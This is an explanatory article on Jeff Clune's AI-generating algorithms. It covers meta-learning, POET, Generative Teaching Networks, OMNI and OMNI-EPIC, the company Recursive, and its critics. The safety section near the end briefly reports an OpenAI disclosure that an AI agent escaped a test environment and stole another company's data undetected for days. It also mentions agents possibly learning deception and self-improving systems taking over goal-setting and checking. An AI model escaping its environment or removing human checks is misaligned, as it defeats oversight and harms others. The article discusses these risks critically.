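# Jeff Clune's AI-generating algorithms: the proposal, the evidence and the critics

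## What Clune proposed in 2019

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is a hypothetical program that starts simple and learns by itself how to produce general AI. The computer scientist Jeff Clune introduced the term in *AI-GAs* (2019) and argued that researchers should shift a substantial share of their effort towards building an AI-GA. He used "general AI" to mean AI at least as smart as humans, but declined to define it more exactly. He thought an AI-GA was somewhat more likely than the usual approach to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He also thought it was more dangerous.

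Clune is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia and has also worked at Uber AI Labs, OpenAI and DeepMind. He earned two degrees in philosophy before his doctorate. In January 2026 he co-founded the company Recursive.

### The manual path

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Each connection between neurons has a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. In the most common method, gradient descent, a program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. For problems without right answers to copy, such as getting a robot to walk, engineers use reinforcement learning. A score called the reward measures how well an agent does, and training adjusts the weights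 to favour behaviour that scores higher.

Before training starts, somebody has to choose the network's architecture (how many neurons, and how they connect), the learning algorithm that will change the weights, and the data or simulated world to train on. In 2019 people made nearly all of these choices by hand.

Clune called this approach the manual path and divided it into two phases. In phase one, researchers find the building blocks of intelligence. He listed dozens of candidates, including convolution (a wiring pattern suited to images), attention mechanisms, external memory and methods of exploration, and asked how many more had yet to be invented. In phase two, some group has to combine dozens or hundreds of these blocks into one working machine. Clune thought people rarely acknowledged how hard that would be. A block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, and engineers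 would have to debug a system of many interacting parts, most of them opaque. The successful combinations he could cite used between six and thirteen blocks. He also doubted that academic science, with its small teams and steady flow of papers, suited a job that might need something like an Apollo programme.

Clune allowed that a few building blocks might be enough, much as physicists have sometimes replaced a clutter of theory with something simpler. But he said he would count that outcome as a vindication of the AI-GA approach, which makes the boundary between the two paths somewhat unclear. He also mentioned a third route, the "mimic path" of copying an animal brain in as much detail as possible, but thought it unlikely to be the fastest because it gives up the efficiency of abstraction.

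An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would learn the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments, instead of having people design them. Clune calls these the three pillars. The approach still needs some starting materials, such as a type of artificial neuron, but he expected it to need fewer than designing AI by hand would.

### Learning the architecture

Architecture search automates the design of a neural network's structure. A program proposes candidate networks, trains and tests each one, and uses the scores to pick a winner or decide what to try next. Clune gave this pillar the least space because it was the best known. Researchers had worked on it for decades, and by 2019 networks found by search had beaten human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks for which specialists had already heavily tuned their own networks.

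How much such a search can invent depends on the parts it can choose from. The search in *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) was typical in that it arranged familiar parts. It designed two small modules of five nodes each, choosing two inputs and two of eleven available operations for every node. A fixed blueprint then stacked copies of the modules into a full network. A later Google system, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations instead. Heaven (2021), in *Getting AI to create itself*, reported that the system arrived at both a neural network and gradient descent without being given either, but that its designs did not yet rival human ones.

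### Learning the learning algorithm

Ordinary training produces a network that can do a particular task. Meta-learning runs a slow outer learning process over many tasks to produce a system that learns new tasks quickly. Clune sorted work on meta-learning into two families.

One family keeps ordinary gradient descent and learns where it should start. Its best-known member is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Write θ for the starting weights and Lᵢ for the error on task i. The inner loop takes a training step on a few examples from that task:

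θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here α sets the size of the step. The program then tests the adapted weights θᵢ′ on fresh examples from the same task, adds up the errors over a batch of tasks, and moves the starting weights so as to shrink that total:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The outer step takes the gradient with respect to the original θ, so the calculation has to differentiate through the inner gradient step. In effect, whole tasks serve as the training examples. The resulting weights may not perform well on any of the tasks at first, but one or a few gradient steps on a task lead to good performance. A network trained this way on many kinds of object might learn to recognise a Segway from a single photograph.

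The other family keeps the weights fixed during the fast learning and relies on a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from each moment to the next and so can act as a memory. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) brought this idea to reinforcement learning at about the same time. In RL², the network receives its latest observation, action and reward, and a signal marking the end of an episode. It keeps its memory through several episodes of the same task and loses it when the task changes. A conventional, slow algorithm sets the weights to maximise total reward over all those episodes. The network can score well only by using early experience to do better later, so its activations end up carrying out a learning algorithm.

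The simplest test was a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where the player must balance trying new machines against sticking with the best so far. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network of Duan and colleagues averaged 83.5 wins, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classic human-designed strategy, and about 50 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 wins, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it matched that strategy's results. So the network could represent a better algorithm than the one it had learned, and the limitation was the slow outer training.

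In theory, either family can express any learning algorithm, but both required a lot of computation, and Clune described the results of the time as limited by computing power and memory. His own group had worked on the "materials" of the learner, such as neurons that can switch learning on or off elsewhere in the network. They used this approach to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to overwrite old skills as it learns new ones, in sequences of up to 600 tasks.

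Meta-learning does leave one large job to people, since someone must still supply the tasks.

### Generating the environments

Clune considered this third pillar the hardest, least studied and least understood. An algorithm that generates learning environments has to produce suitable tasks, a measure of success for each, and a sensible order, which may depend on what the learner can already do. The well-known successes in automatic training did much less. In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. This had produced superb players of Go and the video game Dota, but the world around the players stays the same. Clune pointed out that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

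Clune distinguished two ways of generating environments. In the first, the target-task approach, people name the skill they want and the algorithm looks for training that produces it. He thought this practical when the learner is already fairly close to the goal, but expected it to fail for something as distant as general AI, even if people could agree on a test. Selecting bacteria by their scores on an IQ test would not produce intelligence, because they would all score zero. A measure can also be deceptive, meaning that the changes that raise the score soonest lead to a point where it stops improving. Rewarding engineers for slightly faster cookers would not have produced the microwave oven, because its technology came from radar.

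In the open-ended approach, researchers don't give the algorithm a final goal. It keeps producing new environments and agents that can cope with them, in the expectation that general AI will eventually emerge as the solution to one or more of those environments. The approach is modeled on natural evolution, where gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes that live inside them. Researchers don't have to define intelligence in advance, but nobody can predict how long the process will take or whether it will produce anything useful.

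Clune's group already had one ingredient for this, which they called quality-diversity search. It looks for the best solution of each of many types, such as the fastest tall thin robot and the fastest short fat one, instead of a single best solution. The search also allows goal switching, in which a variant bred for one type replaces the best solution of another type if it performs better there. This can help a line that has stopped improving. These algorithms could not, however, change the environment itself.

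### How POET worked

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, was the group's first attempt to supply that. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a two-legged figure that has to cross an obstacle course in a flat, two-dimensional world. A small neural network drives the walker's hips and knees. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls, and a course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The procedure runs as follows:

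1. POET begins with one flat course and a walker whose network has random weights.
2. Each walker trains on its own course. At every step the program tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's weights and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored well.
3. Once a walker scores 200 or more, POET may copy its course and make small random changes to the copy, such as a wider gap or a higher stump. The new course inherits a copy of the walker.
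4. A filter discards any new course on which the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the survivors, POET gives priority to those least like the courses it has already had, including retired ones in an archive.
5. At intervals POET tries the walkers out on one another's courses, both as they are and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
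6. When the number of active courses passes a set limit (20 in the main experiment), the oldest retire.

The transfers in step 5 are another case of goal switching. In one episode, a walker on the original flat course had learned to shuffle along half-kneeling, which worked well enough there. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, kept tripping, and over several hundred rounds learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 with further training. The kneeling walker, given the same amount of computing without transfer, stopped at 309. In three full runs, roughly half of all replacement attempts succeeded. In three more runs with transfer switched off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

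Wang and colleagues also took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them. On three courses, with gaps, rough ground and stumps respectively, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Many of these walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because falling was penalised more than standing still, an example of a deceptive reward. Training on a sequence of courses that gradually approached the target worked better but still fell well short on the harder ones. The comparison favours POET in one respect, since the researchers drew the targets from its own successes. It is good evidence that an open-ended search can find solutions that direct training misses, but it did not test whether POET could solve a target chosen by someone else. The researchers granted that POET cannot guarantee this, but suggested that in some kinds of environment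 it might still be a more promising way to reach such a target than conventional optimisation.

The greater limitation was the way POET described its courses. A short list of numbers set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground, each with a maximum. The system could make a course harder or change the mix of obstacles, but it could never produce a door, a swimming pool, a game of chess or a sound. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, acknowledged that such a system must eventually run out of new courses to invent. They replaced the list with a small neural network that generates the terrain, which allows far more varied shapes. They also changed the test of novelty, so that a course counted as new if the existing walkers ranked in an unfamiliar order on it. A field of stumps, for example, can favour a high-stepping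 gait that wastes energy on flat ground. The new test could apply to almost any kind of task, but these experiments used it only on obstacle courses.

### Darwin Completeness and Generative Teaching Networks

Clune wanted a method that could describe any possible learning environment. He called such a method Darwin Complete, by analogy with a Turing-complete computer, which can in principle run any program. He proposed having a neural network generate the environment. Recurrent networks are Turing complete, so one could in theory produce anything from a set of labelled pictures to a three-dimensional world with sound, touch and smell.

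The working version was the Generative Teaching Network, which uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, a generator network turns random numbers into training examples, and a new student network trains on them for a few steps. In the outer loop, the program tests the student on real data, then traces the student's error back through all of its training to work out how to change the generator. The examples don't have to look real, as long as the student learns from them.

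The trial task was recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Clune reported that a student network learned four times faster on the generated data than on real data, and described the generated images as completely unrecognisable. In a fuller account some months later, however, Such and colleagues wrote that many of the images were recognisable as digits, though not realistic. Those for a second task, which used colour photographs, were not recognisable at all. They suggested that the generator compresses the real collection by dropping near-duplicates and perhaps by using one image to teach several things. The gain was in speed over the first few dozen training steps, and they did not expect generated data to beat unlimited training on real data.

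Quick, rough training is still useful because it makes architecture search faster. Such and colleagues used generated data to screen 800 random designs and found one with an error rate of 3.84%. A search that used real data reached about the same rate, 3.88%, but took roughly 15 times as much computing time, so work on one pillar (generating data) directly helped another (architecture search).

All of this was target-task generation, however, with a human choosing the final test. Clune suggested combining the generator with POET to make it open-ended. He acknowledged that a description able to express every environment can also express a vast number of worthless ones, and that the search might never get past them. He thought researchers might do better to give up some generality and keep all the environments inside a physics simulator.

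### The question he left open

Clune wrote that he did not know what the environment generator should be rewarded for if people do not name a target, and that finding an answer might open the way to general AI. He suggested two criteria to experiment with. First, a new environment should count as useful if agents from earlier environments learn to do well in it faster than agents starting from scratch. Second, those agents should make learning progress there, which means that the environment is neither too easy nor too hard for them.

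The transfer condition is meant to exclude tasks that are difficult in arbitrary ways and share no structure with other tasks. The learning-progress condition excludes tasks that the learner has nothing more to learn from. Together they go further than POET's filter, which used only a walker's score. But an endless supply of slightly different hills might well satisfy both, since walking skills carry over and each hill takes a little practice. Neither condition tests whether a task is interesting or useful to people, which Clune listed separately as a major open question. One of his ideas was to give the generator access to the internet, so that it could build tasks out of real images, videos and textbooks. Years later, he and others would use foundation models, large models trained on human-made data, to judge which tasks were worth having.

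### Neither evolutionary nor necessarily open-ended

Clune insisted that an AI-GA is not an "evolutionary approach". Evolution was his example of a simple process that had produced intelligence. The outer loop of an AI-GA can use any method of optimisation, including evolutionary algorithms and the gradient methods behind MAML and the Generative Teaching Networks. He also drew the distinction because many machine-learning researchers had dismissed evolutionary methods, and he feared they would dismiss his idea too.

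An AI-GA does not have to be open-ended, because the definition requires only that the algorithm learns how to produce general AI. Someone could give one the goal of passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and it would stop once it had produced a general AI that passed. An algorithm that kept producing new kinds of music forever would be open-ended but not an AI-GA. Clune separately conjectured that open-ended search is the best way to produce general AI, because he expected any fixed target that ambitious to misdirect the search.

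## Whether it is the fastest path, and whether to take it

Clune's case for AI-GAs rests partly on the history of machine learning. For decades people tried to program computer vision by hand, with poor results. They then wrote detectors for edges, textures and other features (HOG and SIFT are well-known sets) and trained a learning algorithm to use them. From about 2012 neural networks had enough data and computing power to learn the whole task, and they did it better. Clune saw the same sequence in speech recognition and translation, and thought it had begun in the design of network architectures. He expected it to continue until the components of machine learning systems were themselves learned.

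The vision example supports only part of this. Learning replaced the hand-written detectors, but people still chose the network, the training method and the pictures, and they knew what counted as a right answer. An AI-GA has to make those choices itself, and in the open-ended version nobody has specified a right answer. So the history is good evidence that learned parts beat hand-made ones where there is a clear measure of success, but weaker evidence about a system that has to invent its own measure.

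Clune's other historical argument was evolution. An unintelligent process started with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind, so he called learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work". He accepted that evolution had used an unfathomable amount of computation. He saw the research problem as finding out which features of evolution mattered and reproducing them with less computation.

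He also had practical reasons. An AI-GA can use as much computing power as anyone can supply, and Clune cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods that can use growing computing power have tended to do best in the long run. An AI-GA also avoids the second phase of the manual path, in which researchers have to combine all the parts. And researchers can start work now on algorithms that might produce general AI, without first finding every building block.

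Clune acknowledged that the manual path needs less computing power, and that the amount an AI-GA needs may not arrive in time. But he wrote that his confidence in AI-GAs would rise greatly if vastly more computing power became available overnight.

### How strong the 2019 claim was

Clune attached "high uncertainty" to his forecast that an AI-GA would come first, and he was more cautious elsewhere in the paper. In the abstract he described the two approaches as roughly equally promising, and in the conclusion he wrote that his overarching goal was not to show that one path is likely to be better or faster. He also expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term, just as HOG and SIFT had produced better vision systems before 2012.

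Clune argued that even someone who gave AI-GAs a 1%-5% chance of being the fastest path to general AI should want "corresponding resources" to go into them, provided the benefits of faster progress outweigh the risks. Read literally, this means that a 5% chance would justify about 5% of the money. That would have been a big increase for a field with very few researchers in 2019, but smaller than the "substantial" shift he asked for in the abstract. He could justify the larger shift only with his own higher estimate or with his other reasons for the research, which did not depend on speed. He thought AI-GAs might show how intelligence arises and produce many kinds of mind to compare, and that they would probably yield useful techniques along the way.

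Clune's claim is also weaker than the claim that open-endedness is essential for AI that surpasses humans. The stronger claim implies that a hand-designed system without open-endedness would fail however long people worked on it, but Clune thought such a system had a real chance of succeeding first.

### From a possibility to a company

According to an article carried by UBC Computer Science (2021), some researchers thought that using machine learning on itself might be the best path to human-level AI. Clune later gave human data a larger role in his own proposal. In 2019 he treated it as an optional aid for the environment generator, but in a March 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL he described pre-training on human data as a fourth pillar. Buteau, in a collection of Clune's remarks, quotes him as calling it "a fantastic accelerant".

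His example was video pre-training, or VPT, which his team at OpenAI had used to teach a network to play Minecraft. The goal was to get a diamond pickaxe, which takes a person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Reinforcement learning starts by trying actions at random, and random key presses will practically never produce a diamond pickaxe.

YouTube had years of footage of people playing the game, but the videos did not record which keys the players had pressed. The team therefore paid people to play while software logged their actions, and used these recordings to train a labelling network to infer each action from the video before and after it. The team ran the labeller over about eight years of video and trained a second network to predict each next action from the past alone. This network could make simple tools, and with some reinforcement learning it could get the pickaxe.

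Clune said that even a planet-sized computer would probably not have learned to do it without the videos. In 2019 he had hoped to avoid needing such a computer by extracting the principles of evolution, whereas VPT avoided it by imitating people. He now expected AI-GAs to catch up with humans by copying them, and then to go further. The abstract of a talk he gave two months later, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, still says only that AI-GAs "may be the fastest path" to general AI, but it lists pre-training among their likely essential ingredients.

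The hedge was gone by the time Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, launched publicly in May 2026. Its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, said that "the fastest path to superintelligence will be realized" by AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The goal was also more ambitious, since superintelligence here means AI well beyond human ability. Investors valued the company at $4.65 billion. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and its other co-founders include Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind.

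The method had changed too. The AI-GA of 2019 was supposed to start simple. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an account by one of the lead investors, sums up the company's thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code." The system would run experiments, find its own weaknesses, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own software, first for AI research and later for other sciences. That plan assumes AI models that can already program, which people built by the manual path with human data. It keeps the open-ended search, the appeal to evolution and the need for large amounts of computing power from 2019. In July 2026 Amazon announced a $410 million agreement to supply that computing power. In the announcement, Socher called recursive self-improvement the "clearest path to superintelligence".

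A company announcement written for investors and recruits is poor evidence of how sure the founders are. Clune's own forecast was more measured. Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that Clune gave self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. These odds don't address whether something else will arrive first.

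### What evolution can prove

Evolution shows that an undirected process can produce intelligence, but not that repeating it is practical. It may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did. People would see the same success whether evolution produces intelligence on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. If the odds are very poor, a faithful re-run would most likely produce nothing, and any estimate of the resources needed would have to include the failed runs. Clever animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree, such as crows and octopuses, are better evidence because human observers could exist without them, but they don't show how likely the last step to human intelligence is.

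Clune responded to the problem of computation by predicting that researchers will identify what environments contributed to evolution, and that this will cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude. He did not estimate how much would be needed without that reduction, or how many orders of magnitude it could save. It seems reasonable to expect some saving, since engineers can skip a lot of what evolution had to do, but without a starting figure we can't tell whether the reduction would make the approach practical.

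Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, objects to comparing AI development to evolution. He instead compares the human genome to a code repository, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained agent. The engineers who write the code take over evolution's role. If Byrnes is right, people could write a good learning algorithm directly and skip the compute-intensive outer search.

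That leaves the original disagreement about whether people can write it. Clune gave his long list of building blocks to suggest that they would find this very hard. But Byrnes's comparison weakens the argument from evolution, because the only process known to have produced something may not be a sensible way to produce it again.

### The difficulty of the third pillar

A generator of learning environments has to produce suitable problems and detect success in them. This is easy enough for obstacle courses, but for mathematics or running an experiment it seems to require much of the competence that the training is supposed to produce. If so, the third pillar may be about as hard as general AI itself.

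Evolution is again the obvious reply, because it had no competent teacher. But evolution already had the natural world to work in, and a simulation has to supply a substitute. How rich that substitute must be is disputed. Much of the complexity in an animal's life comes from other animals, and a simulation with many learning agents produces that complexity without anyone designing it. The exact chemistry of rocks and wood may matter little until some creature starts building technology.

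The record of such simulations is discouraging, though. Clune himself observed that artificial life researchers had tried for decades to start an explosion of complexity by letting agents compete, without coming close. He blamed this on the environments staying fixed. He bet that finding general principles for making good environments would be easier than building a whole curriculum by hand. That is plausible, because a hand-built curriculum for general intelligence would be enormous, but both tasks could be too hard.

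Later systems, including Clune's OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, eased the problem by using foundation models to choose which tasks were worth learning. This makes the third pillar more practical, but because the models' criteria come largely from human writing, it also makes the approach more dependent on the human work it was supposed to replace.

### The success of human data

The strongest models of 2026 were developed from networks that people designed and trained on enormous amounts of human text, images and code. In 2019 Clune listed attention, normalisation, skip connections and sophisticated optimisers among the many building blocks of the manual path. A fairly small selection of these, combined with scale, went much further than his picture of dozens or hundreds of interacting parts would suggest. He also wrote that no amount of computing used to train a machine to recognise images, play Go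 or generate text would suddenly make it sentient. His claim was about sudden leaps, and nobody has established that a language model is sentient. But he classed text generation as a narrow task, and it became the basis of the most general AI systems so far.

His defenders can point out that he predicted the manual path would lead in the near term. On his account, the present resembles the years before 2012, with fully learned systems still to come. He has also made human data part of the plan. But he gave no date by which learned systems should overtake the manual path, so until general AI arrives, every success of the manual path fits his forecast.

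Human data may also stop being a sufficient guide. An agent that copies people can catch up with them, but it needs another source of new problems to go beyond them. This is the best remaining argument for the third pillar, but it gives open-ended search a smaller role than Clune first proposed. Search would take over from human data at a late stage, after pre-training had produced most of the early progress.

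### Whether there are still two paths

Leading AI companies now use AI to build AI. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a commentary on an article by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. According to The Next Web (2026), Recursive differs from the big laboratories mainly in its business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use AI to help their researchers and sell the resulting models, whereas Recursive treats the self-improvement loop as its product.

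If that is the main difference, it makes little sense to ask which path is faster, because a general AI built by human researchers together with AI programmers could count as a success for either. Clune anticipated some of this when he wrote that the paths would influence one another, that people would try hybrids, and that it would often be hard to say which path a project belonged to.

The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Programmers have to check its code because it too often invents things that don't work. On this view, who sets the goals and checks the work matters more than how much of the code AI writes. By that test, the laboratories were still mostly on the manual path in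 mid-2026.

Clune's remark that a manual path with only a few building blocks would vindicate AI-GAs makes the two approaches even harder to distinguish. By that standard, today's language models could count in his favour, since they come from a fairly short recipe and a great deal of learning. But people found the recipe and chose the data. The remark conflates how many building blocks a system needs with who discovers them.

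It also makes the thesis hard to refute. If a short recipe written by humans counts as a success, then Clune is wrong only if general AI turns out to be an assembly of many hand-made parts, which few people now expect. A narrower version of the thesis could still be refuted: systems that choose their own architecture, learning method and training tasks will reach general AI before systems that rely on people to choose them. So far the evidence favours the human choices, though AI is making more of them than it did in 2019.

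### Whether to build it

In 2019 Clune considered AI-GA research more dangerous than the manual path. Scientists might combine the right ingredients and discover only afterwards that they had started a runaway process. He thought this unlikely to happen soon, but didn't rule out a sudden jump. Agents that had to compete in a simulated world might become inclined towards deception or violence because it helped them win. A process modelled on evolution might also cause vast suffering among the simulated creatures. In 2020 he wrote a paper with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman on the tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI.

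In his 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune explains why he went ahead. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. He believes self-improving AI is inevitable, so he thinks people who care about safety should work on it. He also argues that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer by searching automatically for a model's failures, as he and his colleagues had done in earlier work.

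The argument from inevitability is in tension with Clune's 2019 complaint that the field was underinvesting. If extra money and talent can make self-improving AI arrive sooner, they can also leave less time to make it safe, even if somebody would have built it eventually. Anthropic is pursuing similar technology, but according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), it calls full self-improvement "not inevitable" and would support a coordinated international pause under certain conditions. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

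Supervision is already difficult. According to Schlak, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and stolen data from another AI company, and that nobody discovered this for several days. Yang says AI can't yet reliably choose the goals or check the results. Those two jobs are also where people can still step in, and GV describes a system at Recursive that would take over much of both.

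## Can a system keep inventing useful training tasks?

An agent can keep making progress on its training tasks without learning anything worthwhile. In a simulated kitchen, it could keep rearranging the silverware into slightly new patterns forever. The two tests for useful environments that Clune suggested in 2019 would not rule this out. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman et al., 2023), which Clune co-wrote, describes the inability to pick out interesting tasks as an Achilles heel of research on open-ended algorithms.

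Researchers had tried to define "interesting" with formulas, for instance by rewarding an agent for behaving differently from before. But an agent can satisfy such a formula with trivial variations. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) describes a related failure, the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks only novelty can mistake noise for novelty.

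OMNI replaces the formula with a foundation model. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should have learned some of their taste. Zhang and colleagues called a foundation model used this way a "model of interestingness".

### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI first estimates how fast the agent is learning each task. The program tests the agent at intervals and keeps two running averages of its success rate. One of them, p_fast, follows recent results closely, while the other, p_slow, lags behind. The learning progress on a task is the gap between them:

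LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|

Here f is a rescaling that magnifies changes at low success rates, where the agent is just starting to get a task right. Learning progress is zero on a task the agent always fails, and close to zero on one it has mastered. A falling success rate also counts as learning progress, so the agent goes back to tasks it is forgetting.

The program turns these figures into sampling weights, which set how often the agent trains on each task. It then gives the foundation model a description of the simulated world and a list of tasks the agent already does well, and asks which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. Finally, it divides each weight by the total to turn the weights into probabilities.

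Suppose there are 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with the same learning progress. Without the filter, the interesting tasks get 15/105 of the training, or 14%. With the filter, the 90 boring tasks together have 0.09 times the weight of one interesting task, so the interesting tasks get 15/15.09, or over 99%.

### Tests with a known answer

Those task counts come from an experiment in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that repeated these with a number attached, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible tasks that always counted as failures. They ran each method ten times for 100 million steps, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

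They also tried a grid world called BabyAI, with 1,364 tasks made of up to five instructions each, such as going to an object and then opening a door. The median results were:

| Method | Crafter, all tasks learned | Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | BabyAI, tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress only | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 |

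Uniform sampling did badly in Crafter because about 90% of the training went to impossible tasks. Sampling by learning progress alone fixed that and produced most of the overall improvement. Adding the model of interestingness helped most clearly with the harder interesting tasks. Agents trained with OMNI hardly practised the boring tasks but still learned more of them than agents trained with learning progress alone, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can collect several pieces.

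The experimenters had labelled the boring tasks in advance, and the foundation model's choices worked almost as well as those of an "oracle" that used these labels. The model also handled boring tasks that were two interesting tasks joined together, or the same task in different words. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise redundant tasks, but the experiment did not test whether it can recognise valuable tasks that people would have overlooked.

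A third experiment, in a realistic simulated kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks. The language model GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had done them. OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when randomly generated tasks were selected by learning progress and none when tasks were sampled uniformly. But Zhang and colleagues noted that most of the random tasks were too difficult. Some of OMNI's advantage may therefore have come from proposing feasible tasks rather than interesting ones.

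### OMNI-EPIC

In OMNI, people still supplied the simulated world. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the environments too, as computer code. Clune was again a co-author. The system works as follows:

1. It keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three descriptions written by the researchers and grows to include both successes and failures.
2. It picks a task from the archive at random and shows a language model the tasks most similar to it. The model proposes a new one, in ordinary English, that should be interesting and within the agent's reach.
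3. A language model writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code does not run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. A second model of interestingness compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards the task if it adds nothing new. The first model saw only a small part of the archive, so it may have repeated something.
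5. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning. It starts as a copy of an agent that has already learned a similar task.
6. A separate piece of code tests whether the agent has succeeded. If it has not, the language model may make the environment easier or change the reward. After a set number of attempts, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

The success test is separate from the reward because the reward guides training and the test checks whether the agent completed the task. For the task "run forward", the reward might encourage speed and a regular stride, while the test would only check whether the robot had passed a certain point. The agent does not train on the test result, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in the test.

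To see how varied the tasks could become, Faldor and colleagues generated 200 without training any agents, assuming instead that every task had been learned. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but the system invented moving platforms, buttons, levers and ball games with moving targets. Some neighbouring tasks were more alike. Several, for example, involved fetching objects and differed in the surroundings, the number of objects and the time limit. Changing the number of objects is close to what the Crafter experiment had classed as boring. The 200 tasks show how inventive the task writer was, but since no agent attempted them, the experiment didn't test whether they were useful for training.

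The runs with real training were much shorter. In the one that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, agents controlled a simple simulated robot with six possible actions. They learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one task as uninteresting. One agent learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. The system then combined that task with an earlier one to make a bridge with both gaps and moving segments, and the agent learned to cross that too. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

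Fifty people also judged whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and agreed with the automatic test 72.7% of the time. This much disagreement matters because the system uses its record of successes and failures to decide which tasks to propose next, so mistakes can accumulate.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version without an archive and a version without models of interestingness. The full system produced a wider spread of tasks than either. It also produced more new tasks that were solved and that a foundation model judged interesting, but this measure favours a system built around such a model. The spread of tasks is a more independent measure, but it doesn't show that the tasks were worth learning.

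OMNI-EPIC worked within one physics simulator, so it was not yet Darwin Complete. Faldor and colleagues suggested letting it modify simulators or write new ones. A more serious limitation for an AI-GA is that OMNI-EPIC trained a separate agent for each task, whereas Clune's proposal needs the tasks to produce one generally capable agent. The researchers gave no evidence that any agent could generalise across tasks, which they said was not the focus of the work.

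### Whether human taste limits novelty

A model that learned what is interesting from human writing may favour what people already know. Faldor and colleagues acknowledged that OMNI-EPIC might be reproducing environments from its training data. They argued that reproducing them would still be useful, and said they had searched online for the same environments and found none. They also suggested that the models might go beyond human ideas when given a growing archive of new discoveries, but left this for future research.

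The online search rules out simple copying, at least of anything easy to find, but not recombination. A bridge with both gaps and moving segments is plainly a recombination. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that current AI is good at combining existing concepts but seldom invents new ones by itself. They ask whether a model with no concept of number would come up with one after being shown five apples, seven chairs and three people.

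They also define when a new concept, π, is worth having. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a fixed search budget, and let L′(f) be the length once the system has the new concept. The concept has to pay for its own length, L(π), over a whole family of tasks:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

It must also bring some previously unreachable tasks within the budget. The concept of number does both, because it shortens the description of any collection of objects and makes arithmetic possible.

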